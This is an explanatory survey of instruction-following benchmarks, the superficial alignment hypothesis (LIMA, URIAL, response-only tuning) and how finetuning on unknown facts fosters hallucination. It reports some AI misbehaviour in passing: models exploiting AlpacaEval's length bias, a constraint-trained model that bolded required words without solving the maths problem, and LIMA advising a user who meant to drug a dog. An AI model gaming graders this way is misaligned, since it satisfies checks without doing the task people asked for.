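The largest public test of human preference is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where users enter their own prompts and vote between answers from two anonymous models. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 24 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time, so the top models are very close by this measure.

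### Model judges and the length correction

Votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a language model judge responses instead. AlpacaEval, which grew out of the Alpaca project, uses 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response with a fixed baseline response, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

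This judge is biased towards long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the baseline model was told to be concise, its win rate against its normal answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When it was told to give as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%. People had shown a similar bias in earlier data, but developers can exploit a fixed automatic judge much more easily.

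The correction estimates how much of each judgment comes from length and then removes that part. Dubois and colleagues fit this formula to the judge's decisions:

P(win) = logistic(model + φ · tanh(d / s) + instruction)

Here d is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's length preference for this pair of models. The "model" term is the difference in general quality, and the "instruction" term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, and tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. Setting d to zero and averaging the probability over all the instructions gives the corrected win rate.

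With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across its concise and detailed versions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models that had gone through RLHF fell furthest in the ranking, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the length bias. Alpaca won 2.6% of comparisons before the correction and 5.9% after it. Both figures are far below its tie with text-davinci-003, but the opponent here was much stronger.

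The formula corrects only for length. It doesn't remove any bias a judge has towards lists or a confident tone, which are the habits imitation models pick up fastest.

### Instructions that a program can check

A third approach avoids judges. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check, such as writing in lowercase, using no commas or mentioning a word three times. Each prompt contains one to three instructions, drawn from 25 types. The strictest score counts a prompt as passed only if the response follows all its instructions. By this measure, GPT-4 passed 76.9% of prompts in 2023, and Google's PaLM 2 Small passed 43.1%.

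Even these checks need some judgment. If the user asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text search fails because of the added asterisks. IFEval therefore also has a loose score, which checks eight versions of the response, for instance without asterisks or without the first line. The loose score can wrongly pass a response, since removing a line may bring an overlong response under its word limit.

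The bigger limitation is that the program ignores everything it doesn't check. One prompt in the IFEval paper asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample response is "(1) Name: John Gamgee (2) Location: London, England (3) Year: 1876". Here is how it might do under each of the three measures:

- **IFEval:** The program counts 11 words, which is under the limit, so the response passes.
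- **AlpacaEval:** Suppose the baseline wrote three paragraphs about Gamgee's rink, one standard deviation longer. Suppose also that the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2 and that φ is 1.5. The length term is then 1.5 × tanh(−1) = −1.14, and the response has a 21% chance of winning. With the length difference set to zero, the chance is 45%.
- **Human preference:** Some raters will like the short answer because it contains exactly what the user asked for, and others will find the long one more thorough. If four out of ten choose the short one, its win rate is 40%.

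If the response named Thomas Edison instead of John Gamgee, the IFEval result would stay the same, because the program only counts words. The human ratings would hardly change unless the raters looked up the answer, and the model judge would mark the response down only if it could correctly identify who built the rink. A test with reference answers, such as Natural Questions, would catch the error.

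### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Developers had also started generating training data from IFEval's list of instruction types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the skill carried over to new constraints. It introduced IFBench, which attaches 58 new types of constraint to 300 unpublished user prompts. One constraint requires two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench.

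The researchers attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning that models had learned the 25 familiar constraints rather than a general skill. Their own training runs provide some direct evidence. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on that lower range. But the researchers also chose constraints for IFBench because those constraints were challenging, and keeping a ratio of statements to questions is harder than leaving out commas. The gap between the two benchmarks therefore overstates the overfitting by an unknown amount.

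Their results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, show how differently the measures respond to each training stage:

| Training stages | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

SFT alone gave a respectable IFEval score. DPO mostly improved the score on AlpacaEval, which uses a model as the judge. Reinforcement learning with a constraint checker raised the scores on both constraint benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench, but undid more than half of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval. In an extreme case, the prompt was a maths problem about a flower shop, with a list of words to include and a minimum length. The trained model repeated the required words in bold and never solved the problem. Adding a reward for general quality brought the AlpacaEval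 score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30.

The choice of demonstrations can also change one measure without changing the other. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compared ways of selecting a better subset of a training set.

In this 2026 study, training on the selected subsets improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full set gave the best results on IFEval.

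### Scores for current models

IFBench scores have risen a lot since then. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute that made the benchmark, reported 82.9% for Grok 4.20 and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and two smaller Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 was close to the top of a broad index of AI ability. The leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page has Grok 4.3 first, with 83.3%. Declan Jackson, who works at Artificial Analysis, thinks precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training for code and tool use. The constraints have also been public since 2025, so some developers may have trained on similar ones, which could help explain the differences.

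Newer benchmarks are harder mainly because they combine constraints. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread up to three of IFBench's constraints over a conversation and checked only the final response. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the constraints in 48.4% of tasks. On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint and 12.5% of those with three. They met constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain the failures. Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

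Xu and colleagues also tested requirements such as tone and audience, which only a judge can check. Models met about 90% of these requirements when each was counted separately, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Swapping one model judge for another changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average but barely affected the ranking. Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare, even when the rankings agree.

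It also matters which part of a response a constraint applies to. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, asked models to write documents, with constraints either on single sections or on the whole text. The scores below are weighted shares of constraints met:

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
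| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did best overall, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.5. Small differences in the table mean little, because a model judge scored some of the constraints and agreed only moderately with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

Nesting constraints inside one another makes them much harder for models to follow. In *IFHierBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 86.7% of prompts without nesting, 49.3% with one level and 35.3% with three. The study suggests that instruction data mostly contains flat lists of requirements, which is plausible but untested.

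Coding agents, which edit files and run programs over many steps, follow rules less reliably when the rules go against their usual behaviour. In *Harness-IF* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of all rules but 78.6% of those that opposed its usual behaviour, and all 12 models did worse on such rules. Ordinary scores therefore partly credit models for things they would have done without being asked. Long coding sessions are harder still. For most of the 11 models in *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), the rate of following every instruction fell to zero after six turns.

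### When teacher outputs did transfer skill

Gudibande and colleagues advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of imitating closed ones. Imitation later worked well for mathematics. In January 2025, DeepSeek finetuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from the development of its reasoning model R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 55.5% of the problems in the AIME 2024 maths competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

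Style can't explain a gain like this, because only the final answer counts. The most important difference from 2023 is probably the content of the responses. A ChatGPT answer about the first ice rink contains a fact that is useful for questions about ice rinks. A reasoning trace, the model's written working, contains steps that also apply to other problems. A trace for 17 × 24 might show 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. The SFT loss covers all of these tokens, so the student model is trained on the method as well as the result.

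Developers could also check the teacher's output. DeepSeek kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, whereas nobody had checked the ShareGPT conversations for errors. The training data also closely matched the tests, as had the 6,000 factual questions that worked for LLaMA in 2023.

The base models had also improved. DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter model on one that Qwen's developers had trained heavily on mathematics. This supports the 2023 advice about base models, but it also makes it hard to tell how much the traces contributed. The amount of data seems to matter less than one might expect, since Kopiczko and colleagues got better results by training repeatedly on a small set of reasoning examples than by training once on a large set.

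None of this overturns the 2023 result on factual knowledge. A model can use reasoning to multiply two numbers it has never seen multiplied, but reasoning can't supply the name of an ice rink's builder if that name was missing from its training.

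## LIMA: how much a thousand examples can change

If finetuning mainly brings out what a base model already knows, a small number of good demonstrations should be enough. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with exactly 1,000 demonstrations. People wrote nearly all the responses, and no preference training followed, so LIMA shows what human demonstrations do on their own.

The idea behind the experiment, which the team called the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining. Alignment, which here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, then mainly teaches the model which of the many formats it can already produce is the right one for answering users. GPT-3 could continue the moon-landing prompt as a worksheet or as an explanation, and on this view finetuning just makes it produce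 the explanation. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough, at least for the skills that the test prompts require.

### Choosing the examples

Community websites supplied 750 of the examples: 400 from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum. Another 50 came from a research collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 examples, both prompts and responses.

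The researchers took high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They then removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or mentioned other answers. Popular replies on Reddit are often jokes, so they picked the Reddit examples by hand. In the responses they wrote themselves, they kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. For 13 harmful requests, they wrote full or partial refusals with an explanation.

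LIMA aimed for varied prompts and a uniform style of response. The responses were also long. Those from wikiHow averaged 1,811 tokens and those the researchers wrote themselves averaged 334, whereas the median response to a labeler's prompt in InstructGPT's training set was 18 tokens long.

Zhou and colleagues finetuned a base model, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, for 15 epochs. As in OpenAI's experiment, the loss on held-out examples rose while the quality of the responses, as graded by ChatGPT, improved. The team therefore used 50 other prompts to choose the final version by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

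### LIMA against its rivals of 2023

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 new prompts, most of them written by a second group of the researchers. The crowdworkers rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA.

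The comparison with Alpaca was fairer, because the team trained its own version from the same 65-billion-parameter base model as LIMA, using Alpaca's 52,000 teacher outputs. This model did worse against LIMA than text-davinci-003 did. Finetuning on a thousand carefully prepared demonstrations therefore produced a better model than finetuning on fifty-two times as many teacher outputs. The comparison doesn't show whether the human writers, the longer responses or the filtering made the difference.

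The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated 50% as excellent and 12% as failing to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, the figures were 45% and 20%. LIMA was less consistent on safety. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten of these that had malicious intent. In one case, it recommended a medicine to a user who planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog.

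This is good evidence that a few examples can teach a model to behave like an assistant. It is weaker evidence about what the model knows, because crowdworkers also gave high ratings to models trained in 2023 to imitate ChatGPT and missed their factual errors.

### Quality, variety and thirty conversations

Zhou and colleagues tested which properties of the data mattered by finetuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of examples and having ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Filtered Stack Exchange examples also gave better results than the same number from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The team attributed this to the greater variety of Stack Exchange prompts but acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways.

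Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement. This result is narrower than the slogan "less is more", which is based on it. The extra examples all came from one source, and the grade measured helpfulness in chat, so the test could easily have missed gains in mathematics or programming.

Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data made it much better at dialogue. The original 1,000 examples each had one prompt and one response. In ten test conversations, LIMA could refer back to earlier messages, but in six of them it failed to follow a prompt before the end of the third exchange. The researchers then added the 30 conversations, ten of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and finetuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

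Six more examples had a similar effect on documents with a set structure. After training on examples such as a product page with fixed headings, LIMA could write a marketing plan with the sections the user listed, though the training data contained no marketing plans. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model from scratch how conversation works, so both results favour the hypothesis. The results also show how sensitive a model is to a handful of examples, which matters when the examples teach values instead of formats.

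### A prompt in place of finetuning

If finetuning only selects a format, a prompt should be able to do the same. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how much finetuned models differ from their base models. They had a finetuned model write a response, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the token the finetuned model had chosen.

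On average over 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember", which set the tone, organise the answer or begin a refusal. In a response about the Chihuahua, the base model already ranked the breed's name first. The differences were largest near the start of a response and shrank later.

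These percentages make the base model look more capable than it is, because it predicts each token after seeing the finetuned model's preceding words. In the French example, the base model was unlikely to begin with "Le" but likely to continue with "petit chien" once "Le" was there. It therefore agrees on two of three tokens, yet by itself it would probably have continued in English. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about chess, where a weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and finding the other 5% can still be very hard. The token comparison supports the hypothesis for facts the base model can recall once the answer has begun, but it doesn't establish that every changed token is a matter of style.

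Lin and colleagues then replaced finetuning with a fixed prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions for an assistant and three worked examples, totalling 1,011 tokens. Each example response starts by engaging with the question, lists detailed points where appropriate and ends with a summary. OpenAI models graded responses to 1,000 instructions on several qualities from 1 to 5. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while Mistral's own instruction-finetuned version averaged 4.44. With the smaller Llama 2, the finetuned version scored higher, at 4.47 compared with 4.33 for the base model with URIAL. That base model scored only 3.18 with plain worked examples, so much of URIAL's success came from the polished style of its three example responses.

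Even so, Lin and colleagues didn't recommend URIAL for everything, and thought that code, mathematics and agents might still need finetuning. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found a wider gap on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. These are some of their scores, with each developer's official finetuned version for comparison:

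| Base model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, finetuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL wins on the first reply only for the top two models, both from the original study. For Llama 3 and GPT-4, the finetuned versions are well ahead. Developers' post-training had probably improved, while the prompt stayed the same. The official models were also trained with more than demonstrations, including preference training in several cases, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

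When Zhao and colleagues used the same small sets of good examples for prompting and SFT, the two methods produced about equally good first replies, but SFT produced clearly better second replies. The prompts contained only single exchanges, and adding a second exchange to each URIAL example raised the second-reply score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44.

Some of URIAL's apparent effect came from the decoding settings rather than its examples or instructions. With random sampling turned off and a penalty on repeated words, a later Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first replies without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. This makes the base model's ability look even easier to bring out than Lin and colleagues had suggested, though only for single questions.

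### Training on answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues deleted every instruction from the LIMA data, including the 30 conversations, and trained on the responses alone. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 finetuned this way won 43.3% of length-corrected comparisons with one finetuned on the complete examples, while the base model won 2.4%. The result was almost the same for an early OLMo model, whose developers hadn't deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. Removing training responses that began by rephrasing the instruction also made no difference.

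A model may be able to learn to follow instructions it has never seen in finetuning because the base model already tends to match responses to instructions. Hewitt and colleagues found that the Llama 2 base model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than its instruction-finetuned version (77.4%). Suppose that after the moon-landing prompt, the base model gives a worksheet a probability of one in a hundred, a good explanation one in a million and a recipe one in a billion. Training on responses makes everything that looks like an answer more probable. If it does so by a factor of 100,000, the explanation's probability rises to one in ten, and the recipe is still a thousand times less likely than the explanation.

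Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect with prompts. Showing Llama 3.1 8B six answers without their questions raised its first-reply score from 6.25 to 6.98. Pairing the six answers with the wrong questions lowered it to 2.13. A base model can improve without seeing which answer goes with which question, but wrong pairs can lead it to ignore the question.

The examples did not even have to be typical answers. Hewitt and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 only on poems, and it still answered in prose when asked about the names of US states. It won 22.9% of comparisons with the model finetuned on LIMA's data. A model finetuned on school maths problems won 23.7%, and one finetuned on recipes won 14.6%. A model finetuned on chess games won only 2.1%, because it answered almost everything with a chess game.

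They also tried changing the base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules and no training. One rule made the end marker more likely as the response got longer, another penalised repeated tokens, and the third raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular words. The resulting model won only 24.4% of comparisons against a model finetuned on a thousand examples, and some of its answers were poor. But one of the better responses explained kickball, which took knowledge that the three rules couldn't have supplied. These experiments are the clearest support for the hypothesis in the case of basic instruction following.

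### How many parameters change, and where

The size of the change to the network also supports this. With LoRA, a common method, developers leave the original parameters alone and train small added matrices, often less than 1% of the model's size. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K, a school maths test, by training just 13 parameters (26 bytes).

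But they used reinforcement learning, and SFT needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. One likely reason is that the SFT loss also rewards matching the demonstrator's wording, while reinforcement learning on maths only rewards right answers. The result supports the view that the base model already had the skill, but it is weaker evidence about demonstrations, which seem an inefficient way to bring that skill out.

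Researchers have also studied which layers matter most in finetuning. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, from the input at the bottom to the next-token prediction at the top. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that SFT changed the top layers most in OLMo 2 and Mistral models. But when they applied LoRA to one part of the stack at a time, the middle worked best. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training only an upper-middle fifth of the layers gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for training all of them. Training only the top fifth of a 1-billion-parameter model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all layers.

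A larger comparison of SFT runs, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025), also points to the middle layers, where the amount of change correlated most strongly with gains in accuracy. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reset four layers at a time to their values before finetuning. For four of five training sets, resetting the lowest four layers did the most damage. In one case, this cut the score to 9.8, while resetting any other block left it above 55. Resetting the middle layers did little damage.

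Training one block shows whether changes there are sufficient, while resetting a block shows how much the rest of the finetuned network depends on it. Every later layer depends on the lowest ones, so a mismatch there can disrupt all the layers above. Either way, changing only the top layers doesn't work well, so SFT isn't just a surface change to the output. This is compatible with the hypothesis, because selecting a format may well involve the middle of the network.

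### Skills that keep improving with more data

The main criticism is that the evidence for the hypothesis comes mostly from chat. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, finetuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, and tested them on maths, programming, instruction following and questions that require combining two facts. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power law:

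P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 4, ten times as much data would multiply the score by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. A score of 20% would become 36%, then 63% after a second tenfold increase. A third increase would give 112%, which is impossible, so the law can only describe the range tested. Within that range, scores did not plateau at a thousand examples.

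They also compared the two kinds of data directly by finetuning one Llama 3 8B model on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand from GSM8K's training set. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it chose the LIMA model's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24%. This weakens any claim about ability that rests on win rates, including some of LIMA's.

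Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples. Their statistical evidence that better reasoning caused the improvement is weaker. In maths, total mistakes tracked reasoning mistakes (r² = 0.98) only slightly more closely than formatting mistakes (r² = 0.93), and each comparison included only four versions of the model.

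The results refute the claim that a few examples bring a model to its best performance on every task, but it is less clear whether they refute the claim about where capabilities come from. A model that solves more problems after 7,500 examples may have learned new methods, or it may have become more reliable at using methods from pretraining, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. They also argue that finetuning can help a model use facts from after its pretraining, though this has side effects.

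*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) suggests that SFT and reinforcement learning contribute different things. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a minimal amount of SFT on the form of answers was a sufficient starting point for reinforcement learning, which then improved the reasoning. This fits the hypothesis as a description of SFT, but not of all training after pretraining.

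### Measuring adaptation in bits

Part of the dispute comes from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which LIMA left undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measure of length. A task T consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

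C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The second version lets the program use a model's weights θ for free:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P using θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two numbers is the information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, the first number is large and the second is small.

To solve 90% of a set of school maths problems, a program without a language model would have to read English, work out that "three apples and two oranges" calls for addition, plan several steps and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. A program with access to a language model can use the model for most of this. It needs to contain only what gets the model to solve the problems, such as a prompt, some training examples or a set of LoRA matrices. The three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can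 therefore be treated as three ways of writing a short program and compared by length.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues keep programs short by compressing the text with the language model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so predictable text takes very few bits. "Le petit chien", whose tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, takes about 3.8 bits. This total is the SFT loss before training, expressed in bits. A finetuning program stores compressed examples and repeats the training when it runs, so it can be short even if the training changes billions of parameters.

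The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), and 78.4% with one of 151 kilobytes, the size of a single photo. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. The results are more convincing because the researchers used Olmo 3 from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before midtraining added instruction data. The results strongly support the new form of the hypothesis.

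The definition is also compatible with the critics' results because it includes the target score, so the same task can be simple at 72% and complex at 95%. Even much longer programs hardly improved on 78.4%, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that reaching the highest possible score may take considerably more information.

This makes the hypothesis clearer but also easier to satisfy. Nobody has specified how short a program must be, or how well it must score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. The definition also ignores computing time. A short program could make a model practise on its own problems for a year, and most people would say the model learned the resulting skill after pretraining. Since no method can find the shortest program for certain, the measured lengths are upper limits.

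Post-training greatly reduces the program length at which GSM8K scores level off. For the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the score kept rising until programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. For the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it rose until they reached about 0.6 megabytes. After the developers' full post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes brought little further gain for either model. This length is about 500 times shorter than before for Olmo 3 and about five million times shorter for SmolLM3.

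The larger factor is probably inflated. At 16 bits per parameter, 6.2 gigabytes is roughly the size of a complete new set of weights for SmolLM3. The maths training data compresses to less than 4 megabytes, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training should in principle produce the same weights. Even from 4 megabytes, the reduction would be about 3,000-fold. Both models' post-training also included GSM8K training data, which may explain part of the effect.

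This result gives evidence for both sides. The best score for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining, so pretraining had already made strong performance possible, as the hypothesis predicts. But the pretrained model needed far more than a prompt to perform that well, and post-training did most of the necessary adaptation in advance. Post-training also raised the best score for SmolLM3 from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is hard to describe as a change of format.

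## Finetuning on facts the model does not know

If a model's factual knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining, human demonstrations will include some facts the model does not know, because the people who write them draw on their own knowledge. The training loss still rewards the model for producing these facts. Several researchers have argued that this teaches models to make things up. Experiments since 2024 support part of the argument, but they point to different explanations of what goes wrong inside the model.

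### How a correct answer could teach guessing

Suppose a demonstration asks who built the first artificial ice rink and answers "John Gamgee". *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), following a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, distinguishes two cases. If the base model already has the fact, training strengthens the link between the question and the stored answer, as the developer intended. If it doesn't, training still makes "John Gamgee" more probable. The model may just memorise this one answer, which does little harm or good. But it may also learn a more general lesson, for example to give a plausible name whenever a question asks who built something. It will then invent a name for the next such question, even though every demonstration was true.

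Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had already put the problem in terms of probability. Let h be a fact that the writer has and the model lacks. A model that imitates such writers as well as it can will produce a response x with probability

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h).

In effect, the model picks a value of h at random, according to its own probabilities, and then writes as if that value were certain. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, Gamgee, a probability of 0.3 and spreads the rest over other engineers. Because it imitates people who know the answer and state it without hedging, it will always state a name without hedging, and 70% of the time the name will be wrong.

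For this to happen in practice, the demonstrations must contain facts the base model lacks, training must last long enough for the model to learn them, and what it learns must carry over to other questions. The last condition is the least certain, because a network with billions of parameters can easily memorise a few thousand isolated facts without changing how it answers other questions.

Goldberg's argument is only about questions a model has to answer from memory. Commenters on the post objected that InstructGPT's SFT model made things up much less than GPT-3 did, but OpenAI measured this on closed-domain tasks, where the prompt contains the necessary information.

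### Sorting facts by what the base model can recall

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of finetuning on unknown facts, using short questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out which questions their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer correctly, they first gave it each question with ten different few-shot prompts. For each prompt, they collected the most probable answer and 16 random samples.

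A fact counted as highly known if the model's most probable answer was right with every prompt, and as maybe known if it was right with only some. It counted as weakly known if the most probable answer was never right but a randomly sampled one sometimes was. The remaining 36% of facts counted as unknown, because all 170 answers were wrong.

The researchers then finetuned separate copies of the model, each on 6,142 questions and answers with a different share of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so finetuning couldn't supply the answers. A lower score therefore mostly meant that the model was failing on questions it could have answered from what it learned in pretraining.

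The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its score on held-out questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Stopping there, which is called early stopping, made the unknown examples almost harmless, and removing them from the training set hardly changed the test score. The damage came with further training. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs, by which time the model had learned everything in the training set. Across all mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results well:

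accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned)

According to the formula, learning an unknown half of the data costs about 4.2 points, which matches the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The effect was much larger when all the examples came from one category:

| Training facts | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
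|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts alone, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong. Training on maybe-known facts gave the highest overall score, better even than training on highly known facts, because it made the model better at recalling other facts that it did not know well.

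Early stopping is easy, but it may conflict with other goals. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT model for 16 epochs because human ratings kept improving, and raters could easily miss a gradual loss of facts. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model finetuned on many tasks may have a different best stopping point for each.

The study used one model and only short answers. It also measured something slightly different from what Goldberg's argument predicts. The argument is about models inventing answers to questions beyond their knowledge, but the model in this study answered every question, and the score measured how many right answers it lost.

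### Learned guessing or damaged memory

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model can't work out the right response to an unfamiliar training question, it can still lower its loss by learning which responses such questions usually get. They finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards the same split as the questions became less familiar. When the training answers were spread evenly over all four letters, so were the model's guesses.

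This is good evidence that a habit learned from unfamiliar examples carries over to other questions, but it doesn't explain why a model would start to fail on questions it used to answer correctly.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the earlier result with a small Qwen 2.5 model, which lost about 15 points of accuracy on known facts as it learned 8,000 unknown ones. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed stable. They suspected that the loss occurs because new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way.

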